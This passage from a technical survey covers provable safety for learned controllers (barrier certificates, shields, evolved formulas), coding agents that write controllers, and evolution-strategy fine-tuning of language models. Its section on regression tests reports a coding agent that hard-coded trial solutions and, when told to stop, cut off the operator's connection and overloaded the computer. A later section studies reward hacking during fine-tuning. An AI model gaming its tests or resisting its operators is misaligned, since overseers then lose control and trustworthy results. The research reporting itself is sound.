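2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

E is positive in every unsafe state. It starts at or below zero and never increases, so the system can't reach an unsafe state. The states with E(s) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, a set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system can't leave.

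Suppose a system has one state variable and follows s′ = 1.2s + a. Without control, its distance from zero grows by 20% per step. It starts between −1 and 1, and it is unsafe beyond 2 in either direction. The program a = −0.4s gives s′ = 0.8s. The function E(s) = s² − 2.25 is then a barrier certificate:

1. In an unsafe state, s² is more than 4, so E is more than 1.75.
2. In a starting state, s² is at most 1, so E is at most −1.25.
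3. In one step E changes by 0.64s² − s² = −0.36s², which is never positive.

The invariant is the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. The third line holds for every real number s because the decrease equals (0.6s)², and a square can't be negative. For larger systems, the engineer chooses a maximum degree for E, usually 4, and a sum-of-squares solver looks for coefficients that allow a similar rewriting as a sum of squares. The resulting identity covers infinitely many states, including any that random testing would almost certainly miss. It also covers every future step, whereas SMC-ES's certificate for the humanoid covers only the 1,000-step episode.

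The third condition is stricter than safety requires. It would be enough that E(s) ≤ 0 implies E(s′) ≤ 0. Suppose a disturbance can shift the state by up to 0.2 in either direction at each step. The state can then move from 0 to 0.2, which raises E by 0.04 and breaks the third condition, but it can't leave the interval, because 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 is only 1.4. The stricter version is easier to solve because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, which makes the search a convex problem. Zhu and colleagues' paper gives only the stricter version, although one of its benchmarks is a lane-keeping car with the road's curvature as a disturbance.

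### Starting states without a proof

If the solver finds no certificate, the program may still be safe, since a certificate of higher degree might exist. The method's counterexamples are therefore starting states that no proof covers yet, whether or not the program actually fails from them. In SMC-ES, counterexamples are scenarios in which the controller failed.

The method picks an uncovered starting state and tries to find a program and a certificate for a region around it. If that fails, it halves the region's radius and tries again. If it succeeds, it adds the program and its invariant to a list and looks for another uncovered state. It stops when the invariants together contain all the starting states, which an SMT solver confirms. (An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values of the variables can make a logical formula true.)

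Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an oscillator that has two variables, x and y. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that did not contain the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the remaining starting states. The final controller checks which invariant contains the current state and applies the matching program. Switching is safe because each program keeps the system inside its own invariant. The procedure is not guaranteed to finish, because the regions can shrink indefinitely, but it finished on all 15 of the paper's benchmarks.

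### The program as a shield

At each step, the shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would produce. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which has been proved to keep the system inside the invariant.

In the one-variable example, suppose s is 1.2. If the network outputs a = 0, the next state is 1.44 and the shield allows the action. If the network outputs a = 0.2, the next state would be 1.64, so the shield substitutes the program's action of −0.48, which brings the state to 0.96. The shield intervenes because the proof doesn't cover 1.64, even though that state isn't unsafe and the program could have recovered from it.

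The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size or weights, so it would hold even if the weights were random. The network affects only how well the system performs and how often the shield has to act.

### Fifteen benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues simulated each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. On seven of the fifteen benchmarks, with two to four variables, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. If the starting states were random, these networks would already qualify for a statistical certificate at ε = δ = 1%. The table shows the other eight, with the shield's extra running time measured relative to the unshielded network.

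| Benchmark | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Time to synthesise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 67 s |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 998 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 185 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 183 s |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 609 s |
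| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 618 s |

The shield prevented every failure. On a desktop computer, synthesis took about as long as training the network, or less. The shield rarely intervened, even on the oscillator, where it affected about 1.9% of the 5 million actions.

Interventions outnumber failures partly because the network often repeats its mistake. In the 8-car platoon, it chose another unsafe action right after each correction, so the program had to intervene several times before the cars reached a state the network could handle. On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe action and the rest were unnecessary.

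The program could also run without the network, but on every benchmark it took longer than the shielded network to bring the system to a steady state. The cart-pole took 1,913 steps on average with the program alone and 681 with the shielded network. When speed matters little, the program alone would be simpler, and it would be safe under the same assumptions.

### What the proof assumes

The sum-of-squares solver needs a polynomial model, but a pendulum's equations contain a sine, so Zhu and colleagues replace the sine with a Taylor expansion. Its first two terms are accurate to about 0.02% at 23 degrees but give a value 7.5% too low at 90 degrees. The model also advances in steps of 0.01 seconds by Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each step. Zhu and colleagues warn that this can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear systems. The proof is exact for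 the approximate model, but it doesn't cover the approximation error unless the engineer includes that error as a disturbance.

Disturbances need known bounds, which Zhu and colleagues propose estimating by fitting normal distributions to data. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so these bounds and the resulting guarantee for the real machine are statistical. The shield's predictions rely on the same model, so if the model is wrong, the shield may allow an action that takes the real machine out of the invariant.

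When the machine changes, engineers can therefore keep the same network, but they need a new proof. Zhu and colleagues added 0.3 kg to the pendulum and counted 77 failures of the original network in 1,000 runs. They then synthesised a new shield in 581 seconds, and it prevented all 77 failures. Training the network had taken at least 1,500 seconds. The engineer still has to know about the extra weight and include it in the model.

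Later shields do not require an exact model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) leaves some parameters of the model open in the proof and lets the controller use observations to narrow them down. The shield encloses the training environment and makes unsafe states unreachable, so the controller is also safe during training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield learns the transition probabilities from data and updates them during training. The controller has to explore to improve the shield, and the paper describes a trade-off between exploration and safety.

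### Evolving the formulas

Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, evolve a pair of formulas instead of a neural network. One is a controller κ, and the other is a function V that serves as the barrier certificate. V must be at or below zero in the starting states and positive on the edge of the safe region. Within the invariant, it must also fall at a minimum rate until the system reaches a goal region. A pair that meets these conditions proves both that the system stays safe and that it reaches its goal.

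Genetic programming represents each formula as a tree of operations, variables and constants. It creates new candidates by swapping branches between two trees or replacing a branch with a random one. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, then tunes the constants. A candidate's score depends first on how badly it breaks the conditions at about 100 sample states. If it breaks none, the SMT solver dReal checks the conditions over the whole region. The solver either proves that they hold or returns an area from which the method draws counterexamples to add to the samples.

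Unlike the sum-of-squares solver, dReal can handle formulas containing sines and exponentials. No algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly, so dReal checks a slightly loosened version of each one. It never accepts a wrong candidate, though it may reject a correct one.

For a pendulum on a cart, one run produced

κ = −11.08s₁ − 9.33s₂

V = 23.06s₁² + 11.65s₁s₂ + 17.94s₂² − 14.50

where s₁ is the angle and s₂ the angular velocity. Both start between −0.5 and 0.5. V is highest when both have the same sign and are at their limits, where it is −1.34, so the condition on starting states holds.

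Runs on this system took 179 seconds on average when the controller could read the state only every 0.01 seconds. Verdier and Mazo compare this time with published results for two tools that divide the state space into cells. One took 400 seconds and produced a controller with 26,340 pieces, and the other had no result after 12 hours. The short formula is a clear advantage, but the 179 seconds come from runs with a fixed template, where the search only tuned the constants.

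Finding the structure of a formula took longer and sometimes failed. For a voltage converter, 3 of 10 runs succeeded, each after more than 100 generations of about 20 seconds. A second test used the nonholonomic integrator, a three-variable system that no continuous controller can stabilise at a single point. The goal was only to reach a region around that point, and 7 of 10 runs succeeded, in about 20 minutes on average. Six of the seven controllers contained a sudden switch, and the other was a polynomial. The method isn't guaranteed to find a solution, and a failed run doesn't show that none exists.

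### The dimension limit

The number of terms in a polynomial grows rapidly with the number of variables. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the certificate on three benchmarks, with a limit of two hours:

| Benchmark | Degree | Possible terms | Verification time | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2 variables) | 2 | 6 | over 2 hours | – |
| | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 7.82% |
| | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 8.79% |
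| Self-driving car (4 variables) | 2 | 15 | over 2 hours | – |
| | 4 | 70 | 24.0 s | 6.97% |
| | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon (16 variables) | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 8.36% |
| | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 9.19% |
| | 8 | 735,471 | over 2 hours | – |

A higher degree usually gives a larger invariant and fewer interventions, but the shield must then evaluate a longer polynomial at each step. Degree 2 was too low to yield a certificate for the pendulum and the car. The method could not have handled a system with 16 variables that needed degree 8.

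SMT solvers have a similar problem when they divide a region into smaller boxes, because halving every axis of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ pieces. Verdier and Mazo ran into this problem with a three-variable system. A controller that reads the state at intervals acts on the last reading, so the solver needs a second copy of each variable and a timer, which makes seven variables in all. The solver exceeded its 20-second limit for every candidate in a generation, and the method stopped. *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming* (Verdier and Mazo, 2018) reports that an earlier version of the method had solved the same system in nine of ten runs, but that version chose between preselected control values and needed bounds on the approximation error in advance.

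The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. The 18-variable oscillator in Zhu and colleagues' tests is a two-variable system whose signal passes through a 16-variable smoothing filter. Their quadcopter has two variables, while Cao and colleagues' simulated quadrotor has twelve. Walking robots are harder still, because a single polynomial can't represent the sudden change in motion when a foot hits the ground.

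### Larger systems in 2025 and 2026

The largest proofs rely on the system being monotone, which means that raising any state or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a traffic network, for example, extra cars on one road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere at the next step. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, used this property to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method also requires the set of unsafe states to be "upper-closed", so that if one level of congestion is unsafe, any heavier congestion is too.

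These properties remove most of the checking. The method can find the worst outcome for a whole box of traffic states by simulating only the most congested corner, even though a 1,000-dimensional box has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners. Under mild assumptions about how the method divides the state space, the number of simulator queries grows only linearly with the number of variables. The method works without the system's equations, but only if the system is known to be monotone.

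A cart on a track doesn't meet these conditions. The cart is unsafe past either end of the track, so increasing its position can take it from an unsafe state to a safe one. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which could extend the method to other machines. But such embeddings often overestimate where the system can go, so a safe controller may fail to get a certificate.

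Other recent work speeds up proofs for general systems by using a neural network as the certificate. Earlier methods alternated training with a computationally intensive verification step. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by computing the loss for whole sets of states instead of single points. The computed sets always contain the true ones, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The paper reports that the method scales well with the number of variables. But it verifies a system whose controller is already fixed, and it still has to divide the state space to find where the certificate is zero. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a common type of network certificate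 to be valid. Its algorithm can therefore both confirm valid certificates and refute invalid ones. The paper reports its largest improvements on systems with many variables.

Language models can also propose candidate formulas. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests whether they can produce a barrier certificate and a controller that work together, given a system's equations, starting states and unsafe states. A solver can check these proposals just as it checks evolved ones, so a wrong formula wastes time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

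## Coding agents that write the controller as a program

In Zhu and colleagues' method, an engineer supplies a template for the program and random search fills in the numbers. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, can write the whole controller without a template. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) uses the term heuristic learning for a process in which such an agent repeatedly runs the controller, studies the logs and replays of failed episodes, and edits the code to improve it, without changing any network weights. The agent also keeps tests and a record of what it has tried.

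Weng used OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.4 model. He wanted controllers that take little compute, for testing a library of game simulators that he maintains. When he asked only for a strategy that solves the video game Breakout, the result was mediocre. The agent did much better when he asked it to maintain the whole process, including the logs, videos and tests.

Gradient descent is still involved, because it trained the language model. The training data probably included text about Breakout and walking gaits, so the model starts with relevant knowledge that a network with random initial weights lacks.

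### Breakout, from 387 to 864 points

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent worked out which of the game console's 128 bytes of memory hold the positions of the ball and the paddle. Its program predicts where the ball will come down and moves the paddle there. The first version scored 99. The table shows the edits that led to the later scores.

| Score | Problem with the version before | Edit |
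|---|---|---|
| 387 | Not recorded | Remove a "tunnel offset" from the paddle's aim |
| 507 | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, shift the aim by up to 12 pixels |
| 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim for the ball's position 3 steps ahead instead of 6 |
| 864 | The shift pulled the paddle away from the ball when few bricks were left | After the first wall is gone, phase out the shift as the ball approaches, and correct for a one-step delay in the paddle |

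The final program reached the maximum score of 864 in all three of its test games. The published commands for the three earlier scores each run a single game with the same random seed, so those scores show an edit's effect in that game but not its average effect.

The agent got from 387 to 507 by looking at the video and the last few dozen steps, seeing that the ball was moving in a loop, and writing code to break the loop. An evolution strategy would have received only the number 387 as feedback.

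The agent later replaced the memory readings with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours. This version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of play. Weng points out that this figure does not measure how much play it takes to learn the game from images, because the strategy came from the earlier version.

### Walking with a copy of the simulator

For the four-legged Ant, the agent began with a rhythmic gait that averaged 2,292 points. Steering corrections and a more refined leg movement raised the average to 3,162. The agent then added model predictive control. At each step, the controller simulates dozens of small corrections to the gait a few steps ahead in a copy of the simulator, then carries out the first action of the best sequence. With planning, the Ant averaged 6,006 over five episodes. A half-cheetah controller that also combined a gait with planning averaged 11,837.

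Weng describes both results as within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. The comparison is uneven, because model-free methods such as PPO have to choose each action without a simulator. One intermediate Ant controller tested 48 sequences of 8 steps, or 384 simulated steps for every real one, and the log doesn't count these simulated steps. The planner also had a nearly perfect model of the body it was controlling, which no real robot has. SMC-ES reached a verified 6,505 on the Ant without any planning, though details of the two tasks may differ.

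Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, made a fairer comparison by giving the agents the same number of simulation steps as the gradient methods and not allowing them to look ahead in a copy of the simulator. The controllers act on simulated fluids, for example by using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The best program beat the best gradient-trained network on 8 of 13 tasks, matched it on 2 and did worse on 3. Programs can therefore compete with networks without planning ahead, at least on these tasks. Codex, the main agent, cost an average of $11.90 per task.

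### A recorded route through Montezuma's Revenge

Weng also ran the agent unattended on 57 Atari games, with three attempts for each of two kinds of input, images and the console's memory. He scaled the scores so that the human benchmark is 1. After about 10 million steps, the median score was 0.81 with images and 0.59 with memory, while two versions of PPO reached 0.88 and 0.92. The programs were well ahead of PPO after the first million steps, but these figures don't include the cost of running the agent.

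The approach failed on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must explore rooms and collect keys. An earlier search had brought the player closer to the first key without scoring a point. One of the unattended runs then scored 400, but its program essentially replayed 86 short action sequences with almost no regard to what was happening in the game. Weng concludes that such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes. Passing a test can also mean little, since this program scores 400 every time from the same starting point, but a small change at the start could ruin the whole route.

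### Programs for Atari games and robot arms

In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), Kuang, Rong and colleagues had already used a language model to improve Atari controllers written in Python. The table compares their programs' scores and training times with those of two gradient-based methods, PPO and DQN.

| Game | Python program | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
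| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) |

The time savings depend on the baseline. Kuang and colleagues mention that a highly optimised gradient method running 32 games in parallel can score about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes. Their programs also received the position, size and speed of every object instead of the screen image, and the researchers supplied an outline of each program and some hints about strategy.

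Feedback made a large difference here too. The language model could read only short excerpts of play. With rewards from those excerpts alone, the Pong program never got beyond 7 points. With written advice and scores from full games, it reached the maximum of 21.

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to robot arms. A coding agent edits a collection of program files, and an evolutionary search keeps every version that does best on some of the test cases. The final program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70%) across seven simulated tasks, though the agent had practised on only a tenth of these trials. A single coding session with the same model reached 30%, so most of the success came from the repeated search, which cost $2,821.

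The previous best system scored 68.29%, but it had to call a language model up to 66 times during each trial. The RHO program runs without calling one, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly. Its success rate ranged from 100% at wiping up a spill to 1% at fitting a nut. All the tests were in simulation.

### A limit as a line of code

None of Weng's experiments imposed a hard constraint; the programs only had to score points. But he sketches a design for robots in which small neural networks handle perception and a program handles the rules, tests and "safety boundaries", while a language model keeps updating the program. This is attractive because an engineer can read a limit in a program, whereas a network's learned limit is spread over thousands of weights.

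For limits on actions, reading the code can be enough for a proof. One of Garnier and colleagues' programs, which controls waves in a thin liquid film, first clips its intended action ã to the range from −1 to 1 and then smooths it:

aₜ = 0.16 ãₜ + 0.84 aₜ₋₁

The two weights add up to 1, so if the previous action was between −1 and 1, the new one is too. If the first action is within this range, all later ones are, for any valid sensor readings. The same line also prevents the action from changing by more than 0.32 in one step. An engineer could put these two lines after a neural network and get the same guarantee, so the rest of the controller doesn't have to be a program.

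Limits on the state of the machine are harder, because they also depend on the physics. Suppose a cart-pole program contains the rule "if the position is above 2.0, push left". The rule looks safe, since the track ends at 2.4. But if the cart arrives at 3 units per second and can slow down by at most 9 units per second every second, it needs 3² / (2 × 9) = 0.5 units to stop, and it leaves the track. A better rule for a cart moving right at speed v is to push left as soon as

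position + v² / 18 ≥ 2.4

This rule would start braking at 1.9 in the same situation. It still needs a margin for gusts and for the distance the cart travels between decisions. Pushing the cart left also tips the pole to the right. A reviewer can tell what the first rule is meant to do by reading it, but needs a calculation to see that it fails.

### Regression tests as a safety measure

A regression test reruns an old scenario after every edit to check that the program still handles it, since an edit that fixes one problem often causes another. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for 12 competition games and ranked them against programs written by people. In one game, two edits dropped an agent's program to 46th and 43rd place. The agent went back to its best version and eventually reached second place.

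For a hard constraint, the tests would include every scenario in which an earlier version violated it, much as SMC-ES adds counterexamples to its training set. These tests stop known failures from returning, but passing them is weak evidence about other scenarios, because the agent edited the program until it passed. Weng's list of ways heuristic learning can fail includes programs that learn to exploit tests that are too narrow.

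A program can also pass fresh tests and still depend on a detail that none of them varies. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent read the source code of four grid-world games in which the player sees only the nearby squares. The agent's programs succeeded in 100% of new episodes with a 7-by-7 view. When the researchers changed the view to 5 by 5 squares or to the whole grid, the success rate fell to between 0% and 11%. A single revision, without any new practice, brought it back to at least 98.7%, but on a real machine the change in the sensor might go unnoticed until the first accident. A trained network would probably fail after such a change too.

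The agent can undermine the tests. In early runs of RHO, it wrote fixed solutions for individual trials. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues told it to stop, in one case it cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer. They then moved the scoring program and test data to where the agent couldn't reach them, and rejected any version that altered protected files. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write controllers, also hides the tests that determine the final score and shows the agent only its practice episodes. A safety limit needs the same protection, because if the agent is trying to raise its score and can edit the file that contains the limit, deleting the limit may be the easiest way to do it.

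### From a tested program to a guaranteed one

The statistical check that SMC-ES uses is the quickest way to a guarantee, and it works for programs as well as networks. Even a one-line edit afterwards invalidates the certificate, so an agent that keeps improving its program would need a new check for each deployed version, with δ divided among the checks.

A proof is more difficult, because coding agents often write programs that are much harder to analyse than Zhu and colleagues' short formulas. The Breakout program stores the time since it last scored, and every stored quantity adds a variable to the proof. The Ant controller chooses its actions by random sampling in a simulator, so a proof would have to cover every action the sampling might select.

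A shield would avoid this difficulty, provided the engineer keeps it in a file the agent can't edit. The agent could then rewrite the rest of the controller repeatedly without invalidating the proof. None of these groups tested this combination.

### Where pure code reaches its limits

All of this assumes that the program has access to the state of the machine and its surroundings. In Breakout, a program can get this information without a neural network because the objects have fixed colours, and Weng's agent also wrote colour-detecting code for simple tasks in the first-person shooter Doom. But Weng says he can't imagine an agent using pure Python to solve ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs to classify. The RHO programs call neural networks to find objects in camera images, even though their scenes are simulated.

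More information can also make a good program harder to find. When Garnier and colleagues gave the agent measurements from the entire flow around the cylinder instead of from a few sensors, its best score fell from −0.12 to −0.33.

A neural network that supplies the program's inputs weakens any guarantee about the program. Suppose a car must brake when a pedestrian is within its stopping distance. If the network's distance estimate is never off by more than half a metre, the engineer can add half a metre to the stopping distance and the rule still works. But if the network misses the pedestrian, adding a margin doesn't help. The best RHO program compares two detection methods and rejects objects of implausible size, which should catch some errors of this kind. The number that remain has to be estimated by testing, so even if the braking rule were fully proven, the car's guarantee would be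 statistical.

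## Evolution strategies on large language models

Coding agents run on language models with billions of weights, which companies train by gradient descent. Evolution strategies can also adjust networks of this size. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used one to fine-tune language models, which means training finished models further on a particular task. The largest had 8 billion weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as the transformer that Lorenc and Neruda taught to walk. The group works at Cognizant AI Lab, which has since published several papers and blog posts in favour of the method.

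All of this work shapes the model's behaviour through a reward rather than a hard constraint, and none of the results comes with a guarantee. It still raises two questions that matter for safety: whether an evolution strategy is less likely to exploit a badly designed reward, and whether it damages skills the model already had.

### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

Each update uses only 30 noisy copies of the model. Each copy answers the training questions by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so its answers contain no randomness. The update works as it did for the simulated walkers, except that the copies don't come in pairs and the program standardises their scores (to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) instead of ranking them. The program regenerates the noise one layer at a time, so it needs little more memory than running the model does.

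The main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 44 from 28, 3, 4 and 52 as 28 + (52 − 4) / 3. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 questions and tested on 2,000 others. The baselines were PPO, GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. GRPO is a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more probable. All methods evaluated the same number of answers. The evolution strategy used the same settings throughout, while the team tuned the settings for each gradient baseline.

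| Model | Before | GRPO, first implementation | Best gradient method | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 52.8% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 38.8% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
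| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy scored highest on every model, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. An early version of the paper argued that gradient methods can't get the smallest model to start improving, because PPO and GRPO stayed below 1%. In the expanded version, another implementation of GRPO reached 13.0% on the same model.

An independent comparison at Berkeley, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), reversed the ranking. It ran Cognizant's code against a different GRPO implementation on two small models and four mathematical tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper describes the two methods as within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other, which is true except for the Llama model on Countdown, where GRPO scored 37.6% and the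 evolution strategy 15.2%. The evolution strategy's score is close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues reported, but GRPO's is about two and a half times the best gradient result they reported. Weak baselines therefore probably explain much of the evolution strategy's original lead.

Qiu and colleagues later added harder mathematics, Sudoku and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. On the mathematics, Cognizant's blog post *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026) claims only that the method is "competitive" with published gradient-trained models. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the evolution strategy was better when one correct answer among several attempts at a question was enough, and GRPO was better when the model had only one attempt, as a robot controller does.

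### The test behind the reward-hacking claim

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, as Feldt's aircraft-braking programs did. Qiu and colleagues tested for it by training the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of a reference answer|

with lengths in characters. There were two training questions. One was "3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can. The reward ignores whether an answer is correct, so "9" or "#" would score as well as "8".

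GRPO had an optional penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The divergence here measures how much training changed the probabilities of the model's answers. The team tried β = 0 and ten values between 0.01 and 1, with four runs for each value. They identified hacking from answers that were short but consisted of nonsensical symbols instead of words. The table shows the settings that earned high rescaled rewards.

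| Method | Average reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | none |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | none |

The evolution strategy never produced the nonsense answers, even without a penalty. It also changed the model less for a similar reward, and its results varied less between runs. But a small penalty weight β was enough to stop GRPO from hacking the reward, so the evolution strategy's advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to find the right β.

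The evidence is limited. The test set had only eight questions, the averages leave out the models that hacked, and the team used KL divergence as a proxy for whether the answers were still correct. They trained with the evolution strategy four times at each of three noise levels. Even if none of the twelve resulting models hacked, the true rate of hacking could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

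Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. GRPO samples each token at random, so it can find a symbol that scores well by chance and then reinforce it. An evolution strategy favours weights that still score well when noise is added to them, and a hacked solution usually doesn't. If this is right, it protects only against fragile exploits, since the exploit that an evolution strategy found in *Q\*bert* survived the noise.

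### Why thirty copies can be enough

The formula for random search directions makes this method appear unworkable. With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is about 0.00007. For every unit the weights move along the true gradient, they move about 15,000 units at right angles to it.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, another Cognizant paper, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) explain why training works anyway. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on Countdown and 4-by-4 Sudoku, using the same 800 problems in every update. Early in training, some copies beat the current model. Later, all 30 were worse in almost every update, yet the model kept improving.

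Evolution strategies can improve a model even when every noisy copy scores worse than the original, because the sideways movement lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise vectors have almost identical lengths, so each copy moves about equally far from a model that is already good. Suppose the current model solves 500 puzzles. The noise lowers each copy's score by about 10, and the small part of it along the useful direction typically adds or removes 1. The copies then score around 490, but a copy that scores 491 still has better noise than one that scores 489.

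The combined update keeps the useful part and shrinks the rest. For small steps, the expected gain is roughly

α · ‖g‖ · s − (α² / 2N) · C

where α is the step size, ‖g‖ the steepness of the slope, N the number of copies, and C the total downward curvature over all directions. The factor s, between 0 and 1, is the ratio of the spread in scores caused by the slope to the total spread. With Cognizant's settings (α = 0.0005 and σ = 0.001) and s = 1, the update in the example moves half as far in the useful direction as a typical copy does, which gains 0.5 puzzles. The sideways parts of the 30 noise vectors partly cancel, so the update is only about a eleventh as long as the noise in one copy. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the length, so it falls from 10 puzzles to 0.08. The net gain is 0.42 puzzles. With 5 copies the loss would be 0.5 and cancel the gain, while with 300 copies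 the net gain could rise only to 0.49.

The experiments are consistent with this account. On Sudoku, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 copies. With noise four to ten times smaller, some copies beat the current model, but training was slower because individual puzzles flipped between solved and unsolved, which obscured the differences between copies. Updating the model using only the best of the 30 copies, with its noise scaled down to the usual step length, also worked less well than combining them all.

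Dailey and colleagues overstate the novelty by calling this a paradigm shift. The paired update for the cart-pole also never uses the current controller's own score, and their analysis still treats the update as a very noisy gradient estimate. The new contribution is evidence that such large models tolerate so much irrelevant movement. Cognizant's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) hypothesizes that only a small subset of directions affects performance on the task.

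The population size needed depends on the reward. Cho and Han's *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that a population of one can suffice when the reward is the cross-entropy, a smooth measure of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Yes-or-no rewards often need about 30, largely because copies with equal scores provide no information. A hard constraint is also a yes-or-no condition, so it would have the same problem.

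These results don't carry over directly to robot controllers. The same effect did appear when Dailey and colleagues trained a small image classifier from random weights with 16 copies, so it doesn't require a pretrained model. But most of Lorenc and Neruda's runs failed when they halved the number of copies. On a physical robot, the effect would be a drawback, since every trial would use a worse controller than the one the engineer already has.

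### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi and colleagues object mainly that the method erodes earlier skills. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a short text. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. It changed nearly all of them, while GRPO left roughly 95% almost unchanged.

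Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, describe the movement as a random walk. The expected squared distance from the starting weights after T updates is

α² · T · d / N

where d is the number of weights. With Cognizant's settings, a typical weight drifts by about 0.002 in 500 updates, twice the noise in a single copy. The reward corrects any drift that hurts Countdown, but nothing corrects drift that hurts only other skills.

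Cognizant replied in a paper at the end of May 2026 and a blog post in June. In the paper, *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss of earlier skills is temporary drift. In one experiment with a 3-billion-weight model, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 updates and then recovered. They also found that GRPO can cause forgetting, since training with it on logic problems considerably reduced accuracy at school mathematics. Across all their settings, however, the median change in earlier skills was −2.5 points for the evolution strategy and +0.3 for GRPO.

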